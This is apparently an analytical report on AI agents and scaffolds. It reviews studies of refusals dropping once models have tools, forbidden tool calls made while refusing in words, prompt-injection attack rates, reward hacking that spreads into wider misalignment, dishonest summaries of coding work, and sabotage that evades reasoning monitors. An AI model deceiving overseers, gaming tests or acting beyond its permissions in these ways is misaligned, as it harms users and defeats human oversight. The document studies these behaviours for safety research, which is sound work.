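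The separate parts that make a scaffold easy to inspect also make it easy to upgrade. A developer can swap in a better model or a larger memory without changing the rest. An agent might also upgrade itself, because its instructions may be in a text file it has permission to edit, whereas to improve its own weights it would have to work out what billions of numbers do. In 2023, the Minecraft-playing agent Voyager was already writing small programs for its own later use.

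Developers can make the instruction files read-only and log every change, which is harder to do for a goal in the model's weights. But anyone who has copied the code can remove those protections.

Keeping scaffolding ideas secret would probably not have helped for long. Christiano notes that people independently discovered written-out reasoning several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and that tools like AutoGPT also had several separate inventors and became popular before they worked well.

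### The overhang argument

If anyone can make simple improvements, a lab that ignores them leaves a capability overhang, which Christiano compared to dry tinder. In 2023, companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, and agents mattered for performance, a small later investment could cause a sudden jump in what AI could do. Making the easy improvements early would use them up while models were still fairly weak and make later progress slower.

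Suppose that work on agents today brings powerful AI forward by one day. Let c be the number of days that people get back later because the easy improvements are gone, and let v be the value of a later day compared with a day now. The trade is worthwhile if

c × v > 1

Christiano guessed that c was about 0.5, though he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9. He put v at about 2 for technical safety research, because researchers will be able to study the dangerous systems themselves. Those two figures multiply to 1, so the gain and the loss cancel. He thought v was higher for policy, since governments respond mainly to what AI can already do. If v were 4 and c were still 0.5, the gain would be twice the loss.

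One commenter objected that early work also teaches people how to build agents, and that this knowledge will be more dangerous when better models arrive. Another pointed out that the argument depends on the next jump in capability not being catastrophic, since extra time later has no value if the disaster comes first.

The argument is also weaker now than it was in 2023. By Christiano's reasoning, c is high in neglected fields and low or negative in well-funded ones, where spending has less room to grow. Agent training is no longer neglected. If c has fallen to 0.1, a later day would have to be worth more than ten days now to justify speeding up. Labs therefore have little reason to speed up work on agents to reduce an overhang, although they still need to test what their models can do with good scaffolds.

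Christiano also considered the possibility that existing models could already transform the world with the right scaffold. He thought people should then notice this overhang, slow the development of more powerful models and get the useful work out of the fairly safe ones they had. So a large overhang would be a reason to keep using agents while holding back on bigger models.

### Equal capability, or a limit on capability

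The researcher who debated Brandes shares Christiano's starting point. He would rather reach any given level of capability with a weaker text generator plus reinforcement learning and a scaffold than with a stronger text generator alone. Brandes objects that developers should first stay below a dangerous level of capability, and only then ask which design reaches the permitted level most safely.

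Suppose a lab gives two systems 10,000 tasks that would each take an expert two hours. System A is a large model without tools, and system B is a smaller model with tools and a scaffold. Each does something harmful in 100 of the tasks. Reviewers, who see only A's answers but can read B's steps, catch 40 of A's harmful acts and 90 of B's.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task it can complete, in expert hours | 2 | 20 |
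| Harmful acts that reviewers miss in the two-hour tasks | 60 | 10 |
| Able to do a 10-hour break-in at a hospital network | No | Yes |

B is six times safer than A on the tasks both can do. But if the lab's rule is to build nothing that could carry out the break-in, it can deploy only A.

The ranking can reverse even without a fixed limit. Suppose each missed harmful act in a two-hour task costs $1,000, so A causes $60,000 of damage and B $10,000. The lab then also uses B for 1,000 long tasks. B does something harmful in ten of them, and reviewers catch nine. If the one they miss costs $1 million, B's total damage is $1,010,000.

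The lab could try to combine the advantages of A and B by stopping B after the equivalent of two hours' work. B would then be the better choice by either comparison, as long as the limit held. But someone could later raise the limit, or get around it by splitting a 20-hour job into ten short ones. A's limit is harder to remove because it comes from the model itself, although a customer with a good scaffold might extend it too.

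The two debaters partly agree. The researcher accepts that reinforcement learning makes any particular model riskier. He also accepts a version of Brandes's rule, that no lab should exceed a dangerous level of capability without equally strong safeguards. His example is GPT-4, which contained information that would help someone build weapons but usually refused to reveal it. Brandes would keep the limit even with good safeguards. He agrees that systems without open-ended reinforcement learning would be much weaker, but counts this as an advantage because he thinks society would benefit from slower progress.

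Christiano takes competition as given. He writes that the safest course would be to build no powerful AI for a very long time, but that this would require strong international coordination. He sees technical work as a way to reduce what governments have to ask people to give up. If governments do restrict AI development, he thinks a ban on very large models would be easier to enforce than a ban on reinforcement learning, which developers could imitate with other methods.

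Much of this dispute is about what labs do with a better method. Comparing systems of equal capability is the right test if scaffolds and reinforcement learning lead labs to use smaller models. The researcher in the debate hoped they would, and thought OpenAI's reasoning models were already making GPT-5 less attractive to develop, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Kimi K3 is both very large and extensively trained as an agent. Labs have mostly used the new methods to build more capable systems, so comparing systems of equal capability can help a lab decide how to build a system but is little help in deciding how capable to make it.

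## Controlled experiments on safety with and without tools

Researchers can test parts of this dispute by keeping a model's weights fixed, changing its scaffold or tools, and counting how often it does something unsafe. Scaffolds that only add steps have mostly had little effect on average safety scores. Tools have made a larger difference, because models that refuse a harmful request in chat will often act on a matching request when they have the tools to do it.

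### The same questions through three scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models of February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on about 2,600 questions. The models answered directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored answers. Gringras registered the hypotheses and the main analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick convenient results afterwards.

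The questions came from four benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. BBQ checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a passage doesn't say who did something. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. A sycophancy test checks whether the model sides with a user who has just expressed a strong opinion. The last benchmark combines two sets of requests, some harmful and some that only sound harmful, to test whether the model refuses only the harmful ones.

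The ReAct scaffold lets a model alternate between reasoning and using tools for up to five rounds. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviews the answer for bias, flattery and errors, and the first copy may revise it once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits a question into smaller ones, answers each separately and combines the results.

| Setting | Safe answers | Change from direct answers, in percentage points |
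|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 |
| Critic | 75.0% | −0.8 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 |

Gringras decided in advance to treat an average difference within two points as negligible, and ReAct and the critic both fell within that range. Map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

Part of that loss came from how map-reduce handled multiple-choice questions, which made up most of the test. The copies of the model that answered the smaller questions rarely saw the options, and only the final step received the original question again. Gringras reran 200 questions on five models with the options restored at every step. Opus 4.6 had given 189 safe answers directly and 157 through map-reduce, and it gave 186 with the options restored. GPT-5.2 recovered 40% of its loss and Llama 4 recovered none. A company that splits up its customers' questions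 this way should expect worse answers, but it shouldn't conclude that the model has become less honest or more prejudiced.

This led Gringras to test the question format by itself. Five models answered 220 questions twice, once by choosing an option and once in their own words.

| Test | Multiple choice | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share that resist flattery) | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
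| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

Whether the models answered in multiple choice or in their own words changed their scores on the three safety tests by roughly 5 to 20 points. Adding a scaffold that showed the full question to three copies of the model and combined their answers made almost no difference. In multiple choice, the models gave 772 good answers out of 1,100 both with and without the scaffold. In their own words, they gave 837 with it and 843 without it.

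Gringras also scored the two formats differently. Software extracted the chosen option in multiple choice, while another AI model judged the free text. The gap therefore reflects both the models' answers and the judge's strictness, and it may not reveal much about the models' underlying behaviour. It is still large enough to change their ranking. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic in multiple choice, and Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic in free text.

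Averages over six models also hide large differences between them. Under map-reduce, the share of answers in which Opus 4.6 resisted flattery fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while for Llama 4 it rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. A lab that had tested the scaffold on only one of these models would have been wrong to expect the same effect on the other. Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.88, so such a score is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model.

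The wording inside a scaffold can matter more than the number of steps. In another part of the study, the models went through the same four calls with weaker or stronger instructions to look for bias. The weakest instructions changed each model's accuracy on BBQ by less than four points. The most aggressive lowered it for all six models, from 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 to 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. Models answered "unknown" more often, even when the passage contained the answer. On TruthfulQA, however, aggressive instructions to look for misconceptions raised every model's score.

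A lab can learn little from these results about an agent with an email account. The ReAct agents had a calculator, a scratchpad and a search function that could search only the question itself, and about three quarters of their runs used no tool at all. Their near-zero result is evidence that reasoning in steps does little harm, which is a weaker claim than saying that acting does little harm. Gringras measured bias, flattery, truthfulness and refusals, not sabotage or help with weapons. Opus 4.6 also did most of the work on the test software and was one of the models tested. Excluding its results reduces the loss from map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6.

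### Refusing in chat, acting with tools

Tests of harmful requests address the critics' worry more directly. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 plainly malicious tasks, such as ordering a fake passport, and gives models imitation tools to carry them out. Refusal rates ranged from 1.1% for Mistral Large 2 to 88.3% for the largest Llama 3.1 model. The models tested are now old, but the tasks are still in use.

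Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, used them to find out when refusals disappear. They gave eight models with public weights the same harmful requests and changed the setting one step at a time. First the model could only chat. Then it received instructions written for an agent, but no tools. Next it could see suitable tools while being told to reply in words. Finally it was told to use them. These are the refusal rates for five of the models:

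| Model | Chat | Agent instructions | Tools visible | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Calling the model an agent made little difference. Refusals fell in all eight models once the tools were visible, and by the last step the drop ranged from 15.5 to 84.4 points. The smallest drop was in Gemma 4 12B, one of the newest models, but the older Llama 3.1 70B lost only 28.4 points. Eight models aren't enough to establish whether developers are getting better at preventing this.

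The scoring method changed when the tools became visible, which may account for part of the drop at that step. An AI judge scored the replies in the first two settings. In the others, software checked for calls to the relevant tools, so a model that made one harmless-looking search and then stopped could count as having complied. But in four of the five models in the table, the larger drop came at the last step, where the scoring stayed the same. Rodríguez and colleagues also switched off the models' written-out reasoning where they could, and many agents in real use have it on.

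Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, dealt with a different problem, which is that a model with few refusals in chat has few to lose. They counted only the requests that a model had refused in chat:

transfer failure = (refused in chat and unsafe with tools) ÷ (refused in chat)

The requests concerned finance, healthcare, education and law. An unsafe call was one that broke a fixed rule, for instance by changing a record without the required approval. Qwen3 14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat, but with tools it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, a failure rate of 52%. Llama 3.1 70B refused at nearly the same rate in chat but failed on only 23% of the requests it had refused. Command R 7B had the lowest failure rate of the five models, 10%, but it rarely used tools, and every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe.

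Reminding the models about safety cut the failure rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3. Gupta and colleagues recorded the tool calls without running them and stopped after one step, so the test can't show how much damage would have followed. The chat requests also never mentioned tools, while the others named them, which could account for some of the difference.

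The models in these two experiments are fairly small. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, February 2026) tested six larger ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, in 17,420 runs. Most runs involved a request for data that the agent should not have accessed. All six models sometimes refused in words but made the forbidden tool call in the same run. GPT-5.2 did this in 21% of runs under ordinary instructions. When its instructions encouraged tool use, 211 of its 266 refusals in words came with a forbidden call. In some runs it masked personal details in its reply but passed the real ones to a tool.

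Sonnet 4.5 looked much safer than the other five models, avoiding forbidden calls in 80% of runs under ordinary instructions, compared with 21% to 33% for the others. But it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models stayed within the rules only 11% to 24% of the time. A model can score well on this kind of test by doing nothing, but it would then be useless as an agent.

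Those percentages probably overstate the danger in ordinary work. Most of the requests came from people posing as attackers. The simulated tools returned all their data regardless of what the model requested, and in four of the six fields any call to a data tool counted as forbidden. On legitimate requests, the rules mistakenly flagged 3.8% of runs. Cartagena and Teixeira's results show that a model's actions can differ from its words, but because they didn't test the models without tools, the results don't show how the same model would have behaved in chat.

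As a remedy, the researchers tested software outside the model that checked each tool call against written rules and blocked the forbidden ones. The experiment detected no change in how often the models attempted forbidden calls, but personal data appeared in replies less often. The rate fell by 6 percentage points for Sonnet 4.5 and 31 for the Chinese model GLM-4.7. A lab can therefore limit the harm without first fixing the model, as long as a written rule covers the action.

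Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, also cover refusals in chat separately from refusals in agentic tasks. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but refused malicious coding and computer tasks at about the same rate. It also reports that in cybersecurity tests of its coding agent, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but turned down more legitimate ones too. So developers can make agents refuse malicious requests more reliably, but a good result in chat is not evidence that they have done so.

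### How often prompt injection succeeds

In the refusal tests, the person giving the instructions wants something harmful. Prompt injection harms a user who has asked for something ordinary.

Attack success rates depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat's figures come from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

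These numbers also show that the attempts were not independent. If they were, and each had a 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 86% in ten attempts and almost certain in 200. The lower figure suggests that the model resisted some attacks however often the testers repeated them and was vulnerable to others from the start. Multiplying a published rate by the number of attempts would therefore misstate the risk from repeated attempts.

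Later models did better. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest rate of successful attacks yet on a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for attacks on Fable 5 in coding, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The testers allowed 200 attempts in each scenario and adapted their attacks as they went.

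A particular customer's chance of being attacked successfully also depends on how many people try, how skilled they are and what the agent can reach, so these rates don't measure it. Testers search for weak points, so their rates may be far higher than an ordinary user would experience, but a criminal with a new method could succeed more often. The difference between settings is probably the most useful result for a lab deciding what to slow. With the same weights, every attack failed in one environment and about one in six succeeded in another, so a lab can avoid much of the risk by choosing where its agents work.

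### Knowledge that training left out

Tools can also restore what a developer has deliberately kept out of a model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents related to dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject without hurting their performance on unrelated ones. When the test hid the answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also resisted 10,000 further steps of training meant to teach them the missing material.

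The researchers then produced 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. They could still read and use facts they had never learned, so a search tool that found the right page could restore much of the knowledge that filtering had removed. Moonshot's decision to cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro has the same weakness if the model can search the web.

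A second method, called circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous material. This also made the models worse at using the abstracts. But no combination of defences worked when the testers both retrained a model and supplied the text.

The experiment made the model's task easy, because the abstract always contained the answer. A real agent has to find the right source and may need to combine several, and answering a question about a virus is much easier than making one. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that if a search tool can find dangerous information, a person could use the same tool without the model. The models were small and weren't trained as agents. A much more capable model might do more with a good source, or might work out the missing facts without one.

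The result can also support putting knowledge in tools. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a closed model could keep sensitive material in a separate database and open it only to trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. The company can then see who requested the material and shut off access, whereas knowledge in the weights is available to anyone who can get past the model's refusals.

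### When reward hacking spreads

The experiments so far varied the tools or text available to a finished model. A November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues instead examined models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. These models also began to misbehave in other ways. According to Gringras's summary, safety training based on human feedback did not prevent that misbehaviour when the models moved from chat to agentic work. Someone who tested them only in chat could have concluded that the problem was solved.

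This is a reason to distrust chat tests of models trained as agents, but it is weaker evidence that agentic training is to blame. A lab can reward a model for passing coding tests without giving it a browser, an email account or memory between tasks, and the model can still learn to cheat. Two other experiments that Gringras describes also support this. In one, training models to flatter users led some to tamper with their own rewards. In the other, models trained on harmless forms of reward hacking became misaligned in unrelated ways. This fits Bengio's view that rewards can cause trouble even without tools.

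*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found that safety training can increase or reduce harmful behaviour, depending on the design of the training environment. A lab therefore can't use results from another lab's coding tasks to predict how often its own agents will misbehave.

### Reading a model's internal numbers

Keeping problem solving inside the parameters would be easier to defend if people could read what happens there, and they can to a limited extent. Gupta et al. and Rodríguez et al. both examined their models just before the first token of a reply.

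The usual method is simple. Researchers record the model's internal numbers on many harmful requests and many harmless ones, average each group and subtract:

r = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests)

The result is a direction in the model's activation space. Each new request gets a single score for how far its activations lie along that direction.

Using this kind of measurement, Rodríguez and colleagues found that models with tools still registered that a request was harmful but needed a stronger signal before they refused. The failures therefore did not come mainly from an inability to recognise harmful requests, so better warnings about what counts as harmful might not fix them.

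Gupta and colleagues found that a weaker score along their direction predicted an unsafe call in all five models. The prediction's accuracy was between 0.76 and 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At 0.8, a randomly chosen unsafe run would have a weaker score than a randomly chosen safe run four times out of five. That is accurate enough to help decide which actions a person should check, but it would miss too many unsafe calls to be the only safeguard.

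Changing the signal worked less well than reading it. When the researchers restored it to its level in chat, between 13% and 34% of unsafe calls became safe in four of the models. In Gemma, 90% did, but almost always because the model stopped calling tools. Stronger adjustments removed nearly all unsafe calls, but also stopped useful work or turned the output into nonsense.

Both teams knew what they were looking for and had hundreds of labelled examples of it. Researchers looking for a hidden plan to deceive would have no such examples. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model unless the company lets them. Researchers can use it to answer a narrow question about a model's state, but they are still far from being able to follow the model's reasoning.

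### What models can solve without writing

How much needs reading depends on how much a model can work out without writing down its steps. In December 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested this by asking models to answer mathematics problems immediately, with no written working. He rated each problem by how long a typical entrant in a school mathematics competition would need to solve it. Claude Opus 4.5 solved half of the problems that would take such a person about three and a half minutes. The length of problem that models could solve half the time had doubled about every nine months across successive models. If the trend continued for another year, it would reach almost nine minutes.

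That is enough time for a person to do several steps of arithmetic or spot a trick, but much less than the hours agents spend on a task. A model would be far less capable if it could not write out its reasoning, which supports the earlier argument that hard problems force models to reason visibly. But the limit is rising, so some problems that required written steps in 2025 may not require them now.

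The figure in minutes is rough because Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to estimate how long each problem would take people, rather than timing them. Competition problems are also short and self-contained, so the test can't show whether a model would be much worse at silently planning a deception, which requires keeping track of what other people know, or whether it has practised something similar in training.

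### What written-out reasoning reveals

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues made the best-known case for reading models' reasoning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several labs and universities. Like the researcher who debated Brandes, they expect the text a model needs for a hard task to be worth monitoring. They call this opportunity fragile because further training could make the text less informative, especially if it rewards reasoning that merely looks acceptable. They ask developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning is and to consider the result when deciding how to train and release those models.

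The paper presents an argument, and later measurements are mixed. In one experiment that Cartagena and Teixeira cite, models used hints in the material they were given but mentioned them in their written reasoning less than 20% of the time. Written reasoning can therefore leave out something that affected the answer. But the experiment doesn't show that models can hide the reasoning they need for a long, difficult task, because a model can use a hint without writing anything down.

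Cartagena and Teixeira's own results are more encouraging about what a monitor could learn from a model's reasoning. In 222 of the 254 runs they examined in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a forbidden call, the model had identified the risk in its reasoning beforehand. In one run, it wrote that somebody was trying to manipulate it and that it should not help them. It then tried to read four production passwords and keys, reasoning that the system's access controls would decide what was allowed. The controls blocked it. A monitor reading that text could have raised the alarm before the call, even though the reasoning did not stop the model. The classification relied on keywords and nobody measured its error rate, so 222 is approximate.

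Written reasoning has not reliably made models safer by itself, and its advantage is mostly that somebody else can check it. In AgentHarm, having the models alternate between reasoning and action raised the refusal rate from 48.9% to 61.7% for GPT-4o and from 85.2% to 93.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its refusal rate slightly, to 47.7%. Gringras found that step-by-step reasoning changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +5.5 points on 200 questions, and cites another study in which longer reasoning reduced safety across 13 models.

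The Fable 5 system card provides the clearest measurement of that advantage from 2026. According to Digital Applied, testers gave the model opportunities for sabotage while a monitor read its written reasoning, and no sabotage escaped detection. When the model stopped describing what it was doing, 9.2% of the sabotage went undetected. The system card also reports that the model gave dishonest summaries of its own coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6.

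So the text was valuable in this test, and the reports that people are most likely to read have become more honest. But the 100% detection rate applies only to the kinds of sabotage tested, and the testers had set up a monitor specifically to look for sabotage. In ordinary use, the monitor has to pick out a rare event from millions of harmless runs, and even a small rate of false alarms could produce so many alerts that the real one is missed. A company testing its own model also has an interest in the outcome.

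All of this depends on models continuing to reason in text rather than latently. The eight models that Rodríguez and colleagues tested all produce ordinary text one token at a time, which anyone can confirm because the weights are public. For closed models, outsiders depend on what the company discloses. The Fable 5 result shows that this model still did enough of its reasoning in text for a monitor to use, but it can't show that the text contained all of the reasoning. If a lab switched to latent reasoning, its monitors would have only the model's actions and internal numbers. In the Fable 5 test, removing the text let almost one act of sabotage in ten go unnoticed.

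## Tests of how much tools and orchestration add to capability

A lab that limited its work on agents would give up some useful ability. Comparing one model's scores across scaffolds gives some idea of how much. On coding tests, the newest models do about as well in a very simple scaffold as in an elaborate one. Removing tools altogether would probably reduce ability much more than simplifying the scaffold, but the evidence for that is less direct.

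Some of the evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that looked for signs that AI progress had sped up. Epoch found a speed-up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models no external tools, and suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on that kind of test. That would fit with labs improving models faster at work with tools than without them. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of scores from before labs began training models to reason at length, and Epoch compared different benchmarks rather than testing the same model with and without tools.

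### One model, several scaffolds

Many scaffold comparisons use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. An agent edits the project's code and succeeds if the result passes hidden tests. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a controlled study of the Chinese model GLM-5.1 on 100 of these problems. Changing the model's tools, context and feedback raised its success rate from 52.5% to 65.5%, with no change to its weights.

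Stronger models may gain less. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, collects scores for the same models in a minimal scaffold and in the scaffolds their own developers used:

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Developer's scaffold | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 76.2% | 2.0 |

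Companies have a reason to publish their best results, so the reported differences may be slightly too large. The decline is consistent with models having learned during training to do much of what the scaffold did, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) offers a better comparison because it ran newer models on the same 642 tasks under fixed rules. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gives the model a single tool, a command line, and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such time limit. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved about the same number of tasks with each scaffold. Only one of the six comparisons between scaffolds for these two models showed a significant difference, of 1.7 points. Across all the runs, including those of a third model, the choice of task explained 32%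 of the variation in success, the choice of model 2.7% and the choice of scaffold 0.3%.

The scaffold made more difference to token use. K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three scaffolds.

An elaborate scaffold can also make a model perform worse. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared mini-swe-agent with more elaborate scaffolds on 58 chains of coding tasks. None of the twelve comparisons showed an improvement, and in five the model did clearly worse with the more elaborate scaffold. The largest drop was 29.3 points, for GLM-5.3-Flash in the Codex scaffold. This model also broke protected tests in 36% to 62% of the chains in the more elaborate scaffolds, compared with 26% in mini-swe-agent. The best scaffold also depends on the model. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), two models did best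 with Codex and two others with OpenCode.

It is unclear why GLM-5.1 gained 13 points when newer models gained almost nothing. The study changed several things at once, and a poor starting scaffold would have left a lot of room for improvement. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) changed only the way two models received feedback and detected no effect on the quality of their code. Its test software had needed repairs first, because 23 of the original 50 tasks failed even with the known correct solution, and a bug like that could easily be mistaken for a scaffold effect. *HarnessX* (2026) describes software that revises scaffolds automatically. On SWE-bench Verified, the software changed the instructions and settings but never the tools, and the changes helped only models strong enough to act on them.

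Even mini-swe-agent lets a model run commands, so none of these comparisons measures what the model could do without tools. If a lab moved its coding agents to the simplest scaffold, they would probably lose little ability. The move wouldn't make them much safer either, because an unrestricted command line already gives an agent most of what it would need to do damage.

### When more agents help

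In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams, the members worked separately and the software combined their results. In others, they reported to a central coordinator, talked directly to one another, or did both. Every design had the same instructions, tools and total computing budget.

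| Type of task | Team design | Change from a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Central coordinator | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | Members talk to one another | +9.2% |
| Planning in a game | All designs | −39% to −70% |

These are relative changes, so if a single agent scored 30%, an 80.8% improvement would raise the score to about 54% and a 70% decline would lower it to 9%.

Financial analysis suits a team because several agents can examine different parts of the material at the same time. In the planning game, each decision limits the later ones, so one agent has to track the whole situation. A single agent has its full history in one place, while agents in a team must summarize theirs in messages, which uses part of the budget and loses information.

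A small loss at each step can have a large effect on a long task. Suppose that a job takes 20 steps, any mistake ruins it, and a single agent gets each step right 98% of the time. It finishes the job correctly with probability

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

If passing work between agents reduces the success rate at each step to 95%, the probability falls to

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Kim and colleagues found that errors multiplied 17.2-fold in teams of agents that worked separately, and 4.4-fold in teams with a central coordinator that checked the agents' work. A coordinator therefore greatly reduces this multiplication, but a coordinated team can still spread more errors than a single agent makes. Planted instructions can spread through a team in the same way.

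Adding agents also tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. As models improve, more tasks pass that threshold, so a lab that gave up teams but kept single agents might lose little on ordinary work. The researchers' statistical model picked the best design for 87% of configurations it had not seen but explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, so it is more useful for choosing between designs than for predicting scores. The comparison also held budgets equal, which puts teams at a disadvantage they often wouldn't face in real use, where a company can pay for more computing.

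Having a model try the same task several times is a simpler way to use more computing. In *When Agents Fail*, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 71% of 45 coding tasks in an average attempt, and 89% of them at least once in four attempts. The extra attempts help only if the user can tell which one is right. More effort within a single attempt doesn't always help. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 at high effort. At maximum effort it cost $44.70 and scored lower than at the setting just below.

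### Results that depended on agents

Large numbers of agents are most useful when each attempt has little chance of success and a correct answer is easy to recognise. If an attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If each agent independently has a one in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 agents will solve it. Mathematical proofs are well suited to running many agents because a computer can check them.

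On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up" to infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, that is about 100 years of work for one agent, so dividing the work at least made the proof possible within days.

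Smaller collaborations between people and AI have also made progress on the problem. The mathematician Terence Tao reported in November that Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had released a proof of blowup without outside force, produced with heavy use of AI. Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its method after hearing of his and Alpöge's unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. The two efforts may not be independent, so comparing them is a poor test of whether 10,000 agents were necessary.

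Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives other examples of long technical work, including a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that the model wrote in 30 hours. Anthropic also says that the model helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Companies choose such examples to show their products at their best, so they are evidence of what agents can sometimes do, not of how often they succeed.

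The Remote Labor Index assigns agents real freelance projects and measures how often people judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, argues that this result alone shows that the model can do work that was previously impossible for AI, though he finds the model no better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes.

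A chat model without tools could do few of these projects, because the client expects finished files. In that sense, nearly all of the 41.3% depends on tools. But the best agent of 2025 also had tools and succeeded on only one project in 40. Most of the increase since then must come from better models, better training for agentic work, or better scaffolds, and the scores don't show how much each contributed. A lab that stopped agentic training in 2025 but kept giving its models tools might have missed much of that increase.

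### Work that is harder to check

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, has tried to measure how far these gains extend. Its best-known measure is the time horizon. As Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a model has a 50% time horizon of five hours if it succeeds about half the time on software tasks that would take a human expert five hours. By early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The range is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly.

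METR's trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons themselves would change by a factor of 2.3.

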